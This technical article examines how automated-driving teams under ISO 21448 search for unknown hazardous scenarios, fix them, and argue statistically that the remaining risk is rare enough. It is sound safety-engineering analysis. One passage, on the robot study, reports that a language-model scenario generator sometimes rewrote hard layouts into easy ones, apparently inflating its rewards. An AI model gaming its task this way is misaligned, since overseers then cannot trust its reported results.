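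| Restrict the function | Brake more gently when only the camera reports an obstacle | What the car must do |
| Hand over authority | Ask the driver to take over in strong reflections | When the driver must act, and how the car warns them |
| Address misuse | Check that the driver is watching the road | Requirements for monitoring and warnings, or perhaps only the user manual |

ISO defines a functional modification as an "alteration of a functional specification", so every such modification, including a better sensor, formally changes the specification. But a better sensor does not correct a badly chosen requirement, such as too short a following distance.

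In ISO's 2019 examples of restrictions, a lane-keeping system may steer less when it cannot detect the lane clearly, and a car whose camera is blinded by the afternoon sun may continue with reduced authority, using radar and other sensors. At the extreme, when a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the car prompts the driver to take over. This handover must itself be controllable, so it would not work for the tanker, where the reflection disappears before the driver could react.

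Developers cannot always find an adequate remedy for a hazardous scenario. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) discusses heavy snow, which drastically reduces visibility. Developers could add a different type of sensor, or equipment that measures the conditions. If the scenario still fails its acceptance criterion, it moves to the evaluation of residual risk. A car can therefore go on sale with scenarios left in both Area 2 and Area 3 if the overall risk is acceptable.

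### The remedy goes round the loop

The team first decides that, when the sun is low, the car may brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared unless the radar confirms the obstacle. This resolves the tanker scenario. The team then takes the new specification back through clauses 5 and 6, where somebody asks about a pedestrian walking away from a broken-down car. At 100 km/h, the gentler braking doubles the braking distance from 64 metres to 129. If the radar misses the pedestrian, the car may now hit them when it would previously have stopped in time.

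*Risk Management Core* divides risk into two parts, the risk from behaviour that follows the specification and the risk of hazardous departures from it, and requires their sum to stay below the acceptable level. Suppose that level is 8 in some unit, and the original car scores 3 for specified behaviour and 6 for departures such as braking for reflections. Because the specification now requires weak braking for a pedestrian, the braking restriction raises the 3 to 9 while cutting the 6 to 2, which increases the total from 9 to 11.

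The team therefore narrows the rule so that the limit applies only if the obstacle appears inside the outline of a larger vehicle, as a reflection does. The pedestrian on the open road is safe again, and the total falls to 6. The engineers then notice that a motorcyclist riding in front of a lorry also appears inside the lorry's outline, and they add that case to the tests.

For clause 10, the testers borrow a tanker and drive past it with the sun at different heights, with and without a motorcyclist. They also repeat older tests. In 2019, ISO advised retesting functions that depend on the changed one. It also advised testing every release against any triggering event that had produced hazardous behaviour during testing. For clause 11, the testers continue the long drives with the new software.

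Some teams use the scenarios they discover for training. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates difficult scenarios for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. When a scenario exposes a gap, the researchers count that scenario as moved from Area 3 to Area 2. They propose training the policy further on such scenarios and testing it on them between stages of training. A team that does both should reserve some scenarios for testing, since a policy can learn to pass a particular scenario without learning to handle similar ones.

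After release, the team watches for the same problem in customers' cars, using a monitoring process it must define beforehand. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention recordings that start when an emergency system reacts or when the driver unexpectedly takes over. Here, a driver who presses the accelerator during needless braking could trigger one. If the recordings show cars braking beside mirrored vans, the loop starts again. Betschinske and colleagues add that monitoring should check the risk estimate the manufacturer relied on at release. If the team expected one needless braking event per million kilometres and the fleet records five, the estimate was wrong even if nobody has been hurt.

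Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can supply representative figures on how often scenarios occur. They want each car to summarise its drives as a sequence of actions, such as lane changes, with an equation for each movement. Sending these summaries would take far less data than sending full recordings. They have not yet settled how best to turn the summaries into probabilities. The method also concentrates on how road users move, so it could count how often a car overtakes a lorry but would miss details such as how shiny the lorry was.

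### How much of this is binding?

A manufacturer can comply with ISO 21448 without searching as thoroughly as this team did. Putze and colleagues found that the standard's binding statements, those with the word "shall", are abstract and appear only in the "Objectives" at the start of each clause. ISO 26262 and the aerospace standards contain many more requirements. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 of ISO 21448 do not require a manufacturer to quantify any risk.

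The objective of Clause 11 of ISO 21448, as Reichenbächer and colleagues quote it, is to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". One company might take this to require a million kilometres of driving and another ten million. In 2019, ISO stated that only the objectives were normative and that a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved them.

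This freedom is reasonable because a parking assistant and a robotaxi need very different tests. But Putze and colleagues report that under the German regulation on autonomous vehicles, compliance with ISO 21448 is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The assessor then has to judge whether the search was good enough, and Birkemeyer and colleagues complain that the standard gives testers and legislators no way to tell a good set of scenarios from a poor one.

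### What has to be true for the loop to converge

Each round should reduce the remaining risk, and the team should be able to tell that it has. This depends on four assumptions, which ISO does not present as a list.

The search depends on somebody recognising each hazardous scenario the car meets. A test driver could mistake unnecessary braking for a response to something out of view. If the braking lasted less than two seconds and the engineers search their recordings only for braking of two seconds or more, they will miss it too. The scenario would then remain in Area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, even though the car had met it.

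**Remedies must add less risk than they remove.** The team's first restriction failed this test. A remedy can create unknown hazards, and the team found this one only because someone thought of the pedestrian.

The search assumes that the world stays still or changes slowly, but a haulage company may, for example, buy a hundred mirrored trailers next year. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that even after completing every earlier clause, the team may have to reconsider its risk evaluation if traffic regulations or environmental conditions change.

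A simple model shows how these three interact. Let *R* be the risk left at the start of a round. The test cars meet scenarios that account for a share *e* of it, and the team recognises a share *q* of those. The remedies put back a share *a* of the risk they remove, and changes in the world add *w*. The risk after the round is:

*R* − *eq*(1 − *a*)*R* + *w*

With *e* = 0.3, *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, each round removes 12 per cent of the remaining risk. If the world does not change, about 28 per cent of the original risk is left after ten rounds. If changes in the world add 1 per cent of the original risk every round, the total never falls below about 8 per cent. Even these figures are optimistic, because *e* would normally shrink as the team fixes the common scenarios and only rare ones remain.

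A software update makes it unclear how much of the earlier test evidence still applies. Suppose the team had driven 500,000 kilometres before it met the tanker. Those kilometres tested the software as it was before the remedy. If the team discards them, it has to restart the count after every discovery, but if it keeps them all, it assumes that the remedy changed only the response to reflections. That assumption may be reasonable for a handwritten rule with a narrow condition. It is much harder to defend for a retrained neural network, because training on tankers adjusts values that the network also uses to recognise other things.

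## What have search methods found, and what can they not recognise?

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios by analysing a design on paper, running it in simulation, or going through recordings of real driving. One analysis on paper found whole situations missing from a specification because the analysts drew on their own knowledge of roads. Simulation has been better at finding how much noise or clutter a system tolerates. Each method first needs someone to define what counts as dangerous, and that definition can also omit a requirement nobody thought of.

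### Analysis on paper

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) starts from what the car should do and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply it to a car that should brake for a stationary vehicle. The car may hit that vehicle if it brakes too little or not at all, and may be hit from behind if it brakes too hard. Engineers can do this analysis before any software exists. But guide words only vary the intended behaviour, so an analyst can apply them all and still miss that the intended behaviour is itself dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore check the specified behaviour separately.

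System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the driver and the software as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon. They then look for reasons a controller might do any of these things, such as an incorrect estimate of the lane's position. The reason need not be a fault, so the method suits SOTIF. However, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, STPA can generate many scenarios, and only a small portion of them are edge cases, meaning rare situations at the limits of the ODD.

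With their MoSAFE method, Czarnecki and Kuwajima reason backwards from dangerous behaviour to the errors that could cause it. In their main example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and should brake at 1 m/s² to stop 5 metres short. They first confirm that this is safe if everything works. Then they suppose that the car loses sight of the vehicle, accelerates at 1 m/s², and afterwards brakes at up to 8 m/s². They calculate that losses of sight totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash.

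The same equations show when the car is most vulnerable. If it fails to detect the vehicle at the start, it can drive on for almost 7 seconds and still stop in time. Near the end, when it is about 8 metres away and has slowed to 2.5 metres per second, interrupting the braking for 2 seconds is enough to cause a collision. A tester who interrupted the braking at random moments might need many attempts to find this vulnerability.

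The analysts trace the interruption back through the software. The car stops braking if its tracker, which follows objects between frames, reports a clear road. It reports this only after the detector has missed the vehicle several times in a row. For the software of a real research car, MoSAFE predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked this in a simulator, with 100 runs for each number of missed frames from 23 to 27. The car never crashed at 23, crashed in 17 per cent of runs at 24, and crashed every time at 27. The prediction was too cautious mainly because it assumed stronger acceleration than the software used.

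This is a strong result for one scenario, and it gives the team that trains the detector a concrete limit to meet. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think that simulating random sequences of errors would have taken orders of magnitude more runs, though they did not try it. Their backward reasoning does not work for software that consists mainly of neural networks, because its parts exchange values that people cannot interpret. This limitation will matter more as more developers train a single model to drive from images.

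### A planner that had never heard of rescue alleys

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, examined a trajectory planner, the software that chooses a car's path. Every 50 milliseconds, it calculates a path for the next 6 seconds on a German motorway. They used seven kinds of analysis that ISO 21448 suggests, including a review of the ODD, of the algorithm and of extreme values. They arrived at 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies. Some of these were plainly missing requirements:

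| Situation | What the planner lacked | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | Any way to help form a rescue alley, the gap that drivers leave for emergency vehicles | A special driving mode |
| Obstacle ahead and no room for a lane change | Permission to use the shoulder or drive between two lanes | A special driving mode |
| Two lanes merge and priority is unclear | A way to negotiate, so the car may wait for ever | Further research |
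| A vehicle follows too closely | Any regard for that vehicle when braking | Brake hard only when necessary |
| A wild boar runs onto the road | Enough time, perhaps, to find a safe path | A defensive driving mode, and only motorways with game fences |

The analysts found these triggering conditions without running tests. They used their knowledge of motorways, brainstormed, and went through warning signs for uncommon dangers. They also borrowed conditions from an STPA study of lane-keeping, such as kerbs that look like lane markings. For many of the borrowed conditions, they could not tell whether the problem would arise in the planner or in another part of the car.

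Another finding was that the planner's 6-second horizon may be too short. A fast car cannot stop in time if an obstacle lies just beyond it. Conrad and Schildbach therefore limit the speed to the maximum deceleration the road allows multiplied by 6 seconds. At 10 metres per second squared, the limit is 216 km/h. At the lowest grip in the original ODD, where a car can brake at only about 1.5 metres per second squared, it would be 32 km/h. They also exclude temperatures below 4 °C and the most slippery roads from the ODD.

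Much of the list remains unconfirmed. Conrad and Schildbach suspect that certain pairs of extreme values are dangerous, such as the strongest side wind on the most steeply banked road, but leave the simulations for later. They consider only pairs because there are too many larger combinations, so they would miss a danger that needs three extremes at once. Several remedies also require another part of the car to recognise the situation. For example, a rescue-alley mode helps only if something detects the traffic jam and switches the mode on.

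### Search in simulation

A search in simulation needs a list of things to vary, such as speeds, positions and weather, and a score for how dangerous each test was. Sampling methods draw the values at random or work through a grid. Optimisation methods use the score to choose the next test. A common score is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h, the time-to-collision is 3 seconds. At 20 metres it is 2 seconds, so an optimisation method might try 15 metres next.

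*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a search of this kind that produced more difficult cases than random sampling. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a two-step method. Simulated traffic learns to provoke failures, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses the starting conditions by repeatedly altering the most promising candidates. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that searches also differ in their goal. Some look for any failure, some look for the most likely failure, and some estimate how often failures occur. A search for any failure may return a very unlikely crash, such as one that requires three other drivers to make mistakes in the same second.

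According to *SPHINX* (2026), the hand-designed search space limits what search methods can discover. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) states that users generally choose what to vary without using crash records. In the earlier example of passing a stopped van, a search that varies only the van's position and the speed of oncoming traffic will never produce a motorcyclist overtaking from behind.

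Language models can write scenarios more freely. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes systems that turn a written description or a crash report into a scene for a driving simulator. A language model's training text presumably mentions rescue alleys, so the model could suggest a rescue-alley scenario to a team that had forgotten them.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* tests a much narrower version of this idea, on a simulated robot instead of a car. The robot must visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. One language model writes the layouts and another criticises them. If the robot does badly, the system prompts the first model for similar layouts, and otherwise it prompts for new ones. The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times.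 The robot succeeded in 82.0 and 79.6 per cent of runs on the random sets. It succeeded less often and had more collisions on the language models' layouts.

Some of this difference may come from how cluttered the layouts were. The language model usually placed the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. The random layouts had 1 to 20 tiles, with 1 to 10 obstacles in one set and 5 to 10 in the other. Random layouts with the maximum of both would have been a fairer comparison. Some layouts contained more than 10 obstacles, which the instructions forbade, so the robot may have failed in conditions it was not required to handle.

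The researchers learned more by reading the descriptions of the worst layouts. Two of the worst three had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point. The robot also cannot tell when it is boxed in, so it keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside. That suggests a missing requirement about what the robot should do when there is no way out.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, asked how much image noise a driving model can tolerate. The model, Alpamayo R1, takes camera images and produces a path and a sentence explaining it, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. They altered 1,996 clips of real driving in eight ways each, using four levels of noise, darker and brighter images, and two densities of fog, which gave 15,968 tests. They called a noise level safe if the average distance between the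 model's path and the recorded path grew by less than 15 per cent.

Over all the clips, the highest safe level was 50 on their scale. But four of the six types of driving with enough clips, including stopping at signals, were still safe at 70, the highest level tested. The evidence for stopping at signals is weak, since it remained safe at 70 in only 56 per cent of the random resamples of the clips. The 15 per cent rule may also make it look safer than it is. The average error on clean images was 1.31 metres for lane-keeping and 2.47 metres for stopping at signals, so the rule allows 20 centimetres of extra error for lane-keeping and 37 for stopping at signals.

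Stop signals looked worse when Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured how badly the model failed. When the alteration changed the model's explanation, its path moved by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. Among the cases with a changed explanation, 11.8 per cent of those at stop signals fell into the two most severe bands, compared with 2.9 per cent of those in lane-keeping. An engineer who set one noise limit for all driving would miss this difference. However, "severe" here means only a large change of path, because the researchers had no data on whether the car would have hit anything.

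*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator can report failures that do not happen in reality, or give false confidence by hiding ones that do. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes trusting a failure only if it occurs in all three of the simulators used. This should remove many false alarms, but it could also discard a real failure, such as one caused by reflections on a polished tanker that only one simulator draws. Neither the robot study nor the MoSAFE experiment reproduced its failures on a physical machine, so neither shows how many of them are real.

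### Recordings of real driving

Recordings avoid this doubt because everything in them happened, but the few interesting seconds are hard to find. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo filtered logs covering millions of miles with handwritten rules and a model that interprets images and text. They sorted the logs into 11 categories chosen in advance, such as construction, cyclists and "foreign object debris", which includes animals and furniture. The debris category could include a boar even if nobody had listed boars, but a car blocking a rescue alley has no obvious category.

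*nuReasoning* (2026) describes a similar filter in more detail. The researchers cut their logs into 30-second clips, kept one front-camera image per second, and had the model Gemini 3.1 Pro score each clip from 1 to 10. A clip scores 5 or more only if something unusual clearly changed what the recording car did, for example by making it brake or swerve. If something unusual appeared but had no such effect, the clip scores 3 or 4.

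That rule suits its aim of collecting examples of difficult driving, but it would be a poor way to find missing requirements. For example, it would give a lower score to a clip of the car that stays too close to the truck carrying plates of ice, because the car does not react. Because the filter uses only front cameras, it would also miss a motorcyclist approaching from behind.

Other filters look for rarity. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), each element of a scene, such as a type of object, receives a score *r*:

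*r* = log((*N* + *α*)/(*n* + *α*))

Here *N* is the number of images, *n* the number that contain the element, and *α* a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 100,000 images, *α* set to 1 and natural logarithms, a boar that appears in 10 images scores 9.1, and a lorry that appears in 20,000 scores 1.6. An image's total is the sum of these scores, adjusted so that long lists of common objects do not raise it too much. The method finds boar well if the labels distinguish them from other animals. But it scores elements separately, so a motorcyclist riding directly in front of a lorry is treated as ordinary, even if that combination causes the car to make an error.

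Developers can also use logs to check what they have covered. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling fleet recordings with 21 known driving behaviours. The labels would show which of these behaviours the fleet has rarely practised, but would not reveal a behaviour missing from the list.

### New values and new types of scenario

A search can find a new value of something already on its list, such as a higher noise level, or a type of situation that was not on the list. Either can expose a missing requirement, but new types of situation are more likely to, because engineers who already vary a quantity have at least thought about it.

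| Study | What it found | New values or new types |
|---|---|---|
| Czarnecki and Kuwajima | How many missed frames lead to a crash | New values |
| Conrad and Schildbach | Rescue alleys, wrong-way drivers, unclear priority | New types, as far as the planner's specification was concerned |
| *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* | Layouts in which the robot collides or gets stuck | New values, which the researchers grouped into patterns |
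| Priyadershi and Frtunikj | Noise limits and severity for each type of driving | New values |
| *WOD-E2E* | Rare events in real traffic | New examples of listed types |
| *nuReasoning* | Unusual events that made a car react | Mostly new examples, though a new type could pass the filter |

How to classify the robot study is debatable, because a dense cluster near the start is arguably a type of situation. Still, the layouts could contain only obstacles and tiles, so the language model could not introduce a closed door or another robot.

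Conrad and Schildbach's new types were new only to the planner, since any German driver knows about rescue alleys. The study shows that people can find gaps by comparing a specification with common knowledge, but it provides little evidence about situations that are new to everybody.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared seven types of driving, but 438 of their 1,996 clips did not fit any of these types, and they left those clips out of the comparison. The excluded clips may include new types, and they would be a good place to look for any problems the model has in situations that nobody has named.

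### The recognition problem

A search keeps the scenarios that score badly, so it can find only dangers that affect the score. This is a case of what software testers call the oracle problem, the difficulty of working out automatically what a system should have done with a given input. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) describes the problem as unsolved and says that people still have to define the right outcome.

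Conrad and Schildbach considered two hazards for their planner, leaving the assigned lane and hitting something. Suppose a team ran the original planner through a million simulated traffic jams and scored it only on these two hazards. A car that stayed in the middle of its lane with an ambulance stuck behind it would get a perfect score every time. A car that moved aside might cross a lane marking and lose points, and the search would then report the better behaviour as the failure.

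The robot study answers a similar question by assumption. It counts a timeout as a safety risk because a stuck robot may move back and forth and hit something. This is reasonable, but the simulator cannot show how dangerous it is to be stuck. A stationary car, for example, is safe in a parking bay but in great danger on a level crossing.

The assumption affects which discoveries look important. Over 50 runs, one layout caused 144 collisions and 2 timeouts, while another, apparently a revised version of it, caused 89 collisions and 15 timeouts. Which layout is worse depends on how heavily a timeout counts relative to a collision. The reward score used to rank the layouts rated the second one worse, although it caused fewer collisions.

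A score can conflict with even a written requirement. The robot's safety requirement is to have no collisions, but the search looks for similar layouts only if the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average. It can therefore move on from a layout in which the robot has 24 collisions.

### How else could a team notice?

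A team can score harm in general terms instead of checking a list of requirements. If the simulator counts contact with any solid object, it will flag a collision with a boar even though no requirement mentions boar, but the simulator must still contain boar. Some harms are also hard to score without flagging ordinary driving. A penalty for making others wait would flag a car that blocks an ambulance, but also any car that holds up traffic by stopping at a red light.

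Comparing the car with human drivers is more promising for finding missing requirements, because people follow many rules that nobody gave to the car. In the traffic jam, the other drivers move aside and the car does not, so a comparison could expose the gap even if the developers had never heard of rescue alleys. But harmless differences are also common. Even on clean images, Alpamayo R1's path was on average 1.3 to 3.1 metres from the recorded one, depending on the type of driving. Human drivers also have bad habits, and if most of them follow icy trucks too closely, a car that does the same will not stand out.

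Checking whether models disagree also requires no known correct answer. Priyadershi and Frtunikj in effect compare a model with itself, using clean and noisy versions of an image, and found that a changed explanation was a useful warning that the model's path had changed too. But if the model overlooks a pedestrian in both versions, its answers agree and the comparison misses the error. Two separate systems can also share a gap. Conrad and Schildbach add a backup planner that runs on its own computer and uses a different method of calculation, but it follows largely the same requirements as the main planner. If those requirements omit rescue alleys, both planners will stay in the middle of the lane.

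People can notice things that no score measures. The researchers in the robot study watched some of the simulations and saw that the system occasionally rewrote a difficult layout into an easy one, which may explain its surprisingly high average rewards. They could not have watched every run, because each method produced 25,600, and one person would need more than ten working weeks to watch that many at a minute each.

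Teams therefore use filters to choose which clips people review, so reviewers do not see what the filters miss. Adding some randomly chosen clips that no filter flagged would help with common problems but would do little for rare ones. If a problem appears in one clip in 100,000, a reviewer who watches 1,000 random clips has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and then still has to recognise it. An ambulance driver would probably spot a blocked rescue alley at once, while an engineer checking for collisions might see only a car waiting in traffic.

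## How much testing would show that the remaining unknowns are rare enough?

A manufacturer cannot prove that it has found every danger, so it has to argue that those remaining will rarely hurt anybody. Test driving can support that argument even if nobody knows what the remaining dangers are, since a car that drives for long enough will encounter them. But if the tolerable rate of harm is low, the direct calculation gives hundreds of millions of hours of driving, and the methods that reduce this figure rely on assumptions that may be false if a requirement is missing.

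### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

An acceptance criterion states how much residual risk is not unreasonable. A validation target is a value, such as a number of hours without a given event, that the developer uses to argue that the car meets the criterion. ISO 21448 lists four principles from which a developer can derive a criterion:

- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable": the developer reduces the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.
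- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good": the new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
- MEM, minimum endogenous mortality: the system may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.
- Positive risk balance: people must come to less harm with the system than without it.

Werling and colleagues use the last of these for BMW's level 3 system. In their illustrative figures, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour. The automated car's rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than one, must stay below this rate. The comparison uses averages, which may hide differences in who is injured.

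For emergency braking, ISO's annex uses a different benchmark, which Betschinske and colleagues examine. Under this benchmark, the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. A developer can estimate how far people drive per rear-end collision by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions. The benchmark is strict because most needless braking hurts nobody, but it is also lenient because it is set as if the system prevented every rear-end collision, which no such system does.

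### The calculation in Annex C.2

Suppose a manufacturer tolerates 10⁻⁸ harms an hour, or one in 100 million hours. If harmful events arrive independently and at a constant average rate *R*, a car has a probability of e^(−*Rt*) of driving for *t* hours without one. The manufacturer wants a car that is only just at the limit to have no more than a small chance, 1 − *α*, of getting through the test by luck. Here *α* is the confidence level. Solving for *t* gives the event-free driving time:

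*t* = −ln(1 − *α*)/*R*

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test takes about 300 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years.

The best-known result of this kind for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, summarise its message as saying that testing requires extensive mileage, so other methods and adaptable regulation are needed. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, complains that Kalra and Paddock cite neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made similar calculations in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier.

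Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 shortens the test by counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm. Needless braking causes an injury only if another vehicle is close behind, its driver fails to react in time and the collision is bad enough. Putze and colleagues reproduce the formula:

*A* = *R* × *P*(E) × *P*(C) × *P*(S)

*A* is the tolerable rate of harm, and *R* is now the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. *P*(E) is the probability that somebody is exposed to the danger when the behaviour occurs, *P*(C) the probability that nobody then controls it, and *P*(S) the probability that the resulting harm is severe enough to count. If each probability is 0.1, the tolerable rate of the behaviour is 10⁻⁸/0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. The event-free test shrinks to about 300,000 hours, which the same thousand cars could complete in under two weeks.

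This method suits unknown scenarios quite well because testers count every needless braking event, whatever set it off. The reflection in the polished tanker would count even though nobody had listed reflections. But the test driving has to resemble customers' driving, and Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO also wants the testing as a whole to cover the possible scenarios representatively. The team must also have chosen the right behaviour to count, since a test that counts needless braking will not detect a car that blocks a rescue alley.

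ISO sets no minimum confidence level, and its example uses 67 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues write that raising this to 99 per cent multiplies the required test distance by 4.6. The formula gives a factor of about 4.2, and 4.6 would be correct for a starting level of 63 per cent.

A car that shows the behaviour less often than the manufacturer tolerates can still fail the 95 per cent test, because a single event is a failure. At half the tolerated rate, the car has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. Even at a tenth of that rate, it fails about one time in four. After a failure, the team modifies the car and starts again. If the modifications achieve nothing, repeated attempts make the test too easy to pass. A car exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

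### Three objections and a better bound

Putze and colleagues, who also criticised ISO's definitions, find three faults in the formula. One is that it treats severity as depending only on whether somebody controlled the situation. But an uncontrolled rear-end collision is worse at 120 km/h than at 30 km/h, so *P*(S) must also depend on what the car did and where.

The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour. In the example of the truck carrying ice, a car can be hit by the ice because it followed too closely or because it swerved badly, and both belong in the total. If the tolerable rate were split equally among ten behaviours that could cause the same harm, the test would grow from 300,000 hours to 3 million, although the same hours could serve for all ten.

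Their last objection concerns the three probabilities, which ISO's example takes as "known from field data". Those data come from other cars. A car that is routed mostly onto motorways will spend more time behind trucks, so even exposure depends partly on the car's own route planning. Errors in the three probabilities multiply, so if each is really 0.2 instead of 0.1, a car at the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour causes eight times the tolerable harm.

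Their replacement adds up every known combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E* that can lead to the harm *H*:

*P*(*H*) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*B* | *T*) × *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) × *P*(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*)

The vertical bar means "given". The sum is an upper bound because it counts an accident twice if two combinations occur together. Putze and colleagues want developers to justify every value for the particular car, but do not settle how to obtain all of them.

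This deals with the three objections, but it assumes that harm occurs only through combinations somebody has identified. An unlisted triggering condition adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. The corrected bound is therefore better for calculating known risks than unknown ones. A developer would still need something like ISO's cruder count of hazardous behaviour to account for an unlisted condition such as the tanker.

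### Estimating the chance of meeting something new

A team can also estimate how often its cars will meet a type of scenario that does not appear in its data. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts this estimate to deployed machine-learning systems.

Suppose a team sorts 10,000 encounters into scenario types and finds that 40 types occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type is:

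40/10,000 = 0.4 per cent

If the team removed one of its 10,000 encounters at random, the chance that no other encounter of the same type remained would be exactly 40 in 10,000, because only 40 encounters are the sole example of their type. The next encounter on the road would be compared with 10,000 encounters instead of 9,999, so the chance that it is of a new type is almost the same.

The team can make this estimate without knowing how many types are missing. A related formula, Chao's lower bound, gives a minimum for that number by dividing the square of the number of types seen once by twice the number seen twice. If ten types occurred twice, at least about 80 types are missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the reasoning to types that appear in the data, but too rarely for a model to handle reliably.

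A 0.4 per cent probability that an encounter is new to the car is probably far too high. If the car has ten encounters an hour and behaves hazardously in one of every hundred new ones, it behaves hazardously 4 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is 40 times the rate tolerated in the calculation above.

The estimate also assumes that the next encounter is drawn from the same mixture as the earlier ones. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that unusual events often arrive together. Pedestrians look different at Halloween, and a blizzard affects every car in a region at once. A fleet that stops testing in September may have very few encounter types that it has seen only once and still be unprepared for Halloween.

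The other assumption is a fixed list of types, and the estimate depends heavily on how the team draws up that list. For the same car on the same road, the estimate will rise if the engineers split every type by the colour of the nearest vehicle, because many more types will occur only once. It will fall to zero if they put everything into a single type such as "driving".

For this reason, the estimate can fail to reveal a missing requirement. Suppose the data contain 600 traffic jams, and an ambulance came up from behind in three of them. If nobody on the team has thought of rescue alleys, all 600 are classed as "traffic jam", one of the most familiar types on the list. The estimate measures how often a situation will fit none of the team's categories, and those categories come from the same people who wrote the specification.

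### Why the tail matters

Two cars can fail equally often today but at very different rates in the future. Suppose both fail once per 1,000 hours, one from a single cause and the other from 1,000 causes that each produce a failure once per million hours. Suppose also that engineers repair each cause perfectly the first time it appears.

| Test hours | Car with one cause | Car with 1,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
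| 0 | One failure per 1,000 hours | One failure per 1,000 hours |
| 10,000 | Almost certainly repaired | About 990 causes left; one failure per 1,010 hours |
| 1 million | Repaired | About 368 causes left; one failure per 2,700 hours |
| 5 million | Repaired | About 7 causes left; one failure per 148,000 hours |

After a million hours, the second car still has about 37 per cent of its causes. Each has had one chance in a million of appearing in every hour, and (1 − 10⁻⁶) multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.37. Zhao and colleagues give the general form for a single cause. If it makes the car fail with probability *q* in a randomly chosen scenario, the expected failure probability after *t* tests and any repair is:

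*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*

Under this formula, the contribution of a frequent cause soon disappears, and a very rare cause contributes little to begin with. The largest contribution comes from causes that appear about once in the whole period of testing, which the team has a fair chance of missing.

Koopman (2018), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same argument with larger numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at NASA. Koopman assumes that a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and that a fleet is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 possible surprises, the fleet encounters each one about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the fleet encounters only 1 per cent of them. Fixing these reduces the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

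Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the warning to ISO 21448, arguing that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios to be highly confident might cost more than any company could afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

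It is uncertain whether real traffic is like this, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A team can get some idea only by driving and recording how often new causes appear. In Koopman's first example, new causes stop appearing. In the second, a billion miles of driving reveal about 1,000 causes, and the last hundred appear almost as quickly as the first hundred.

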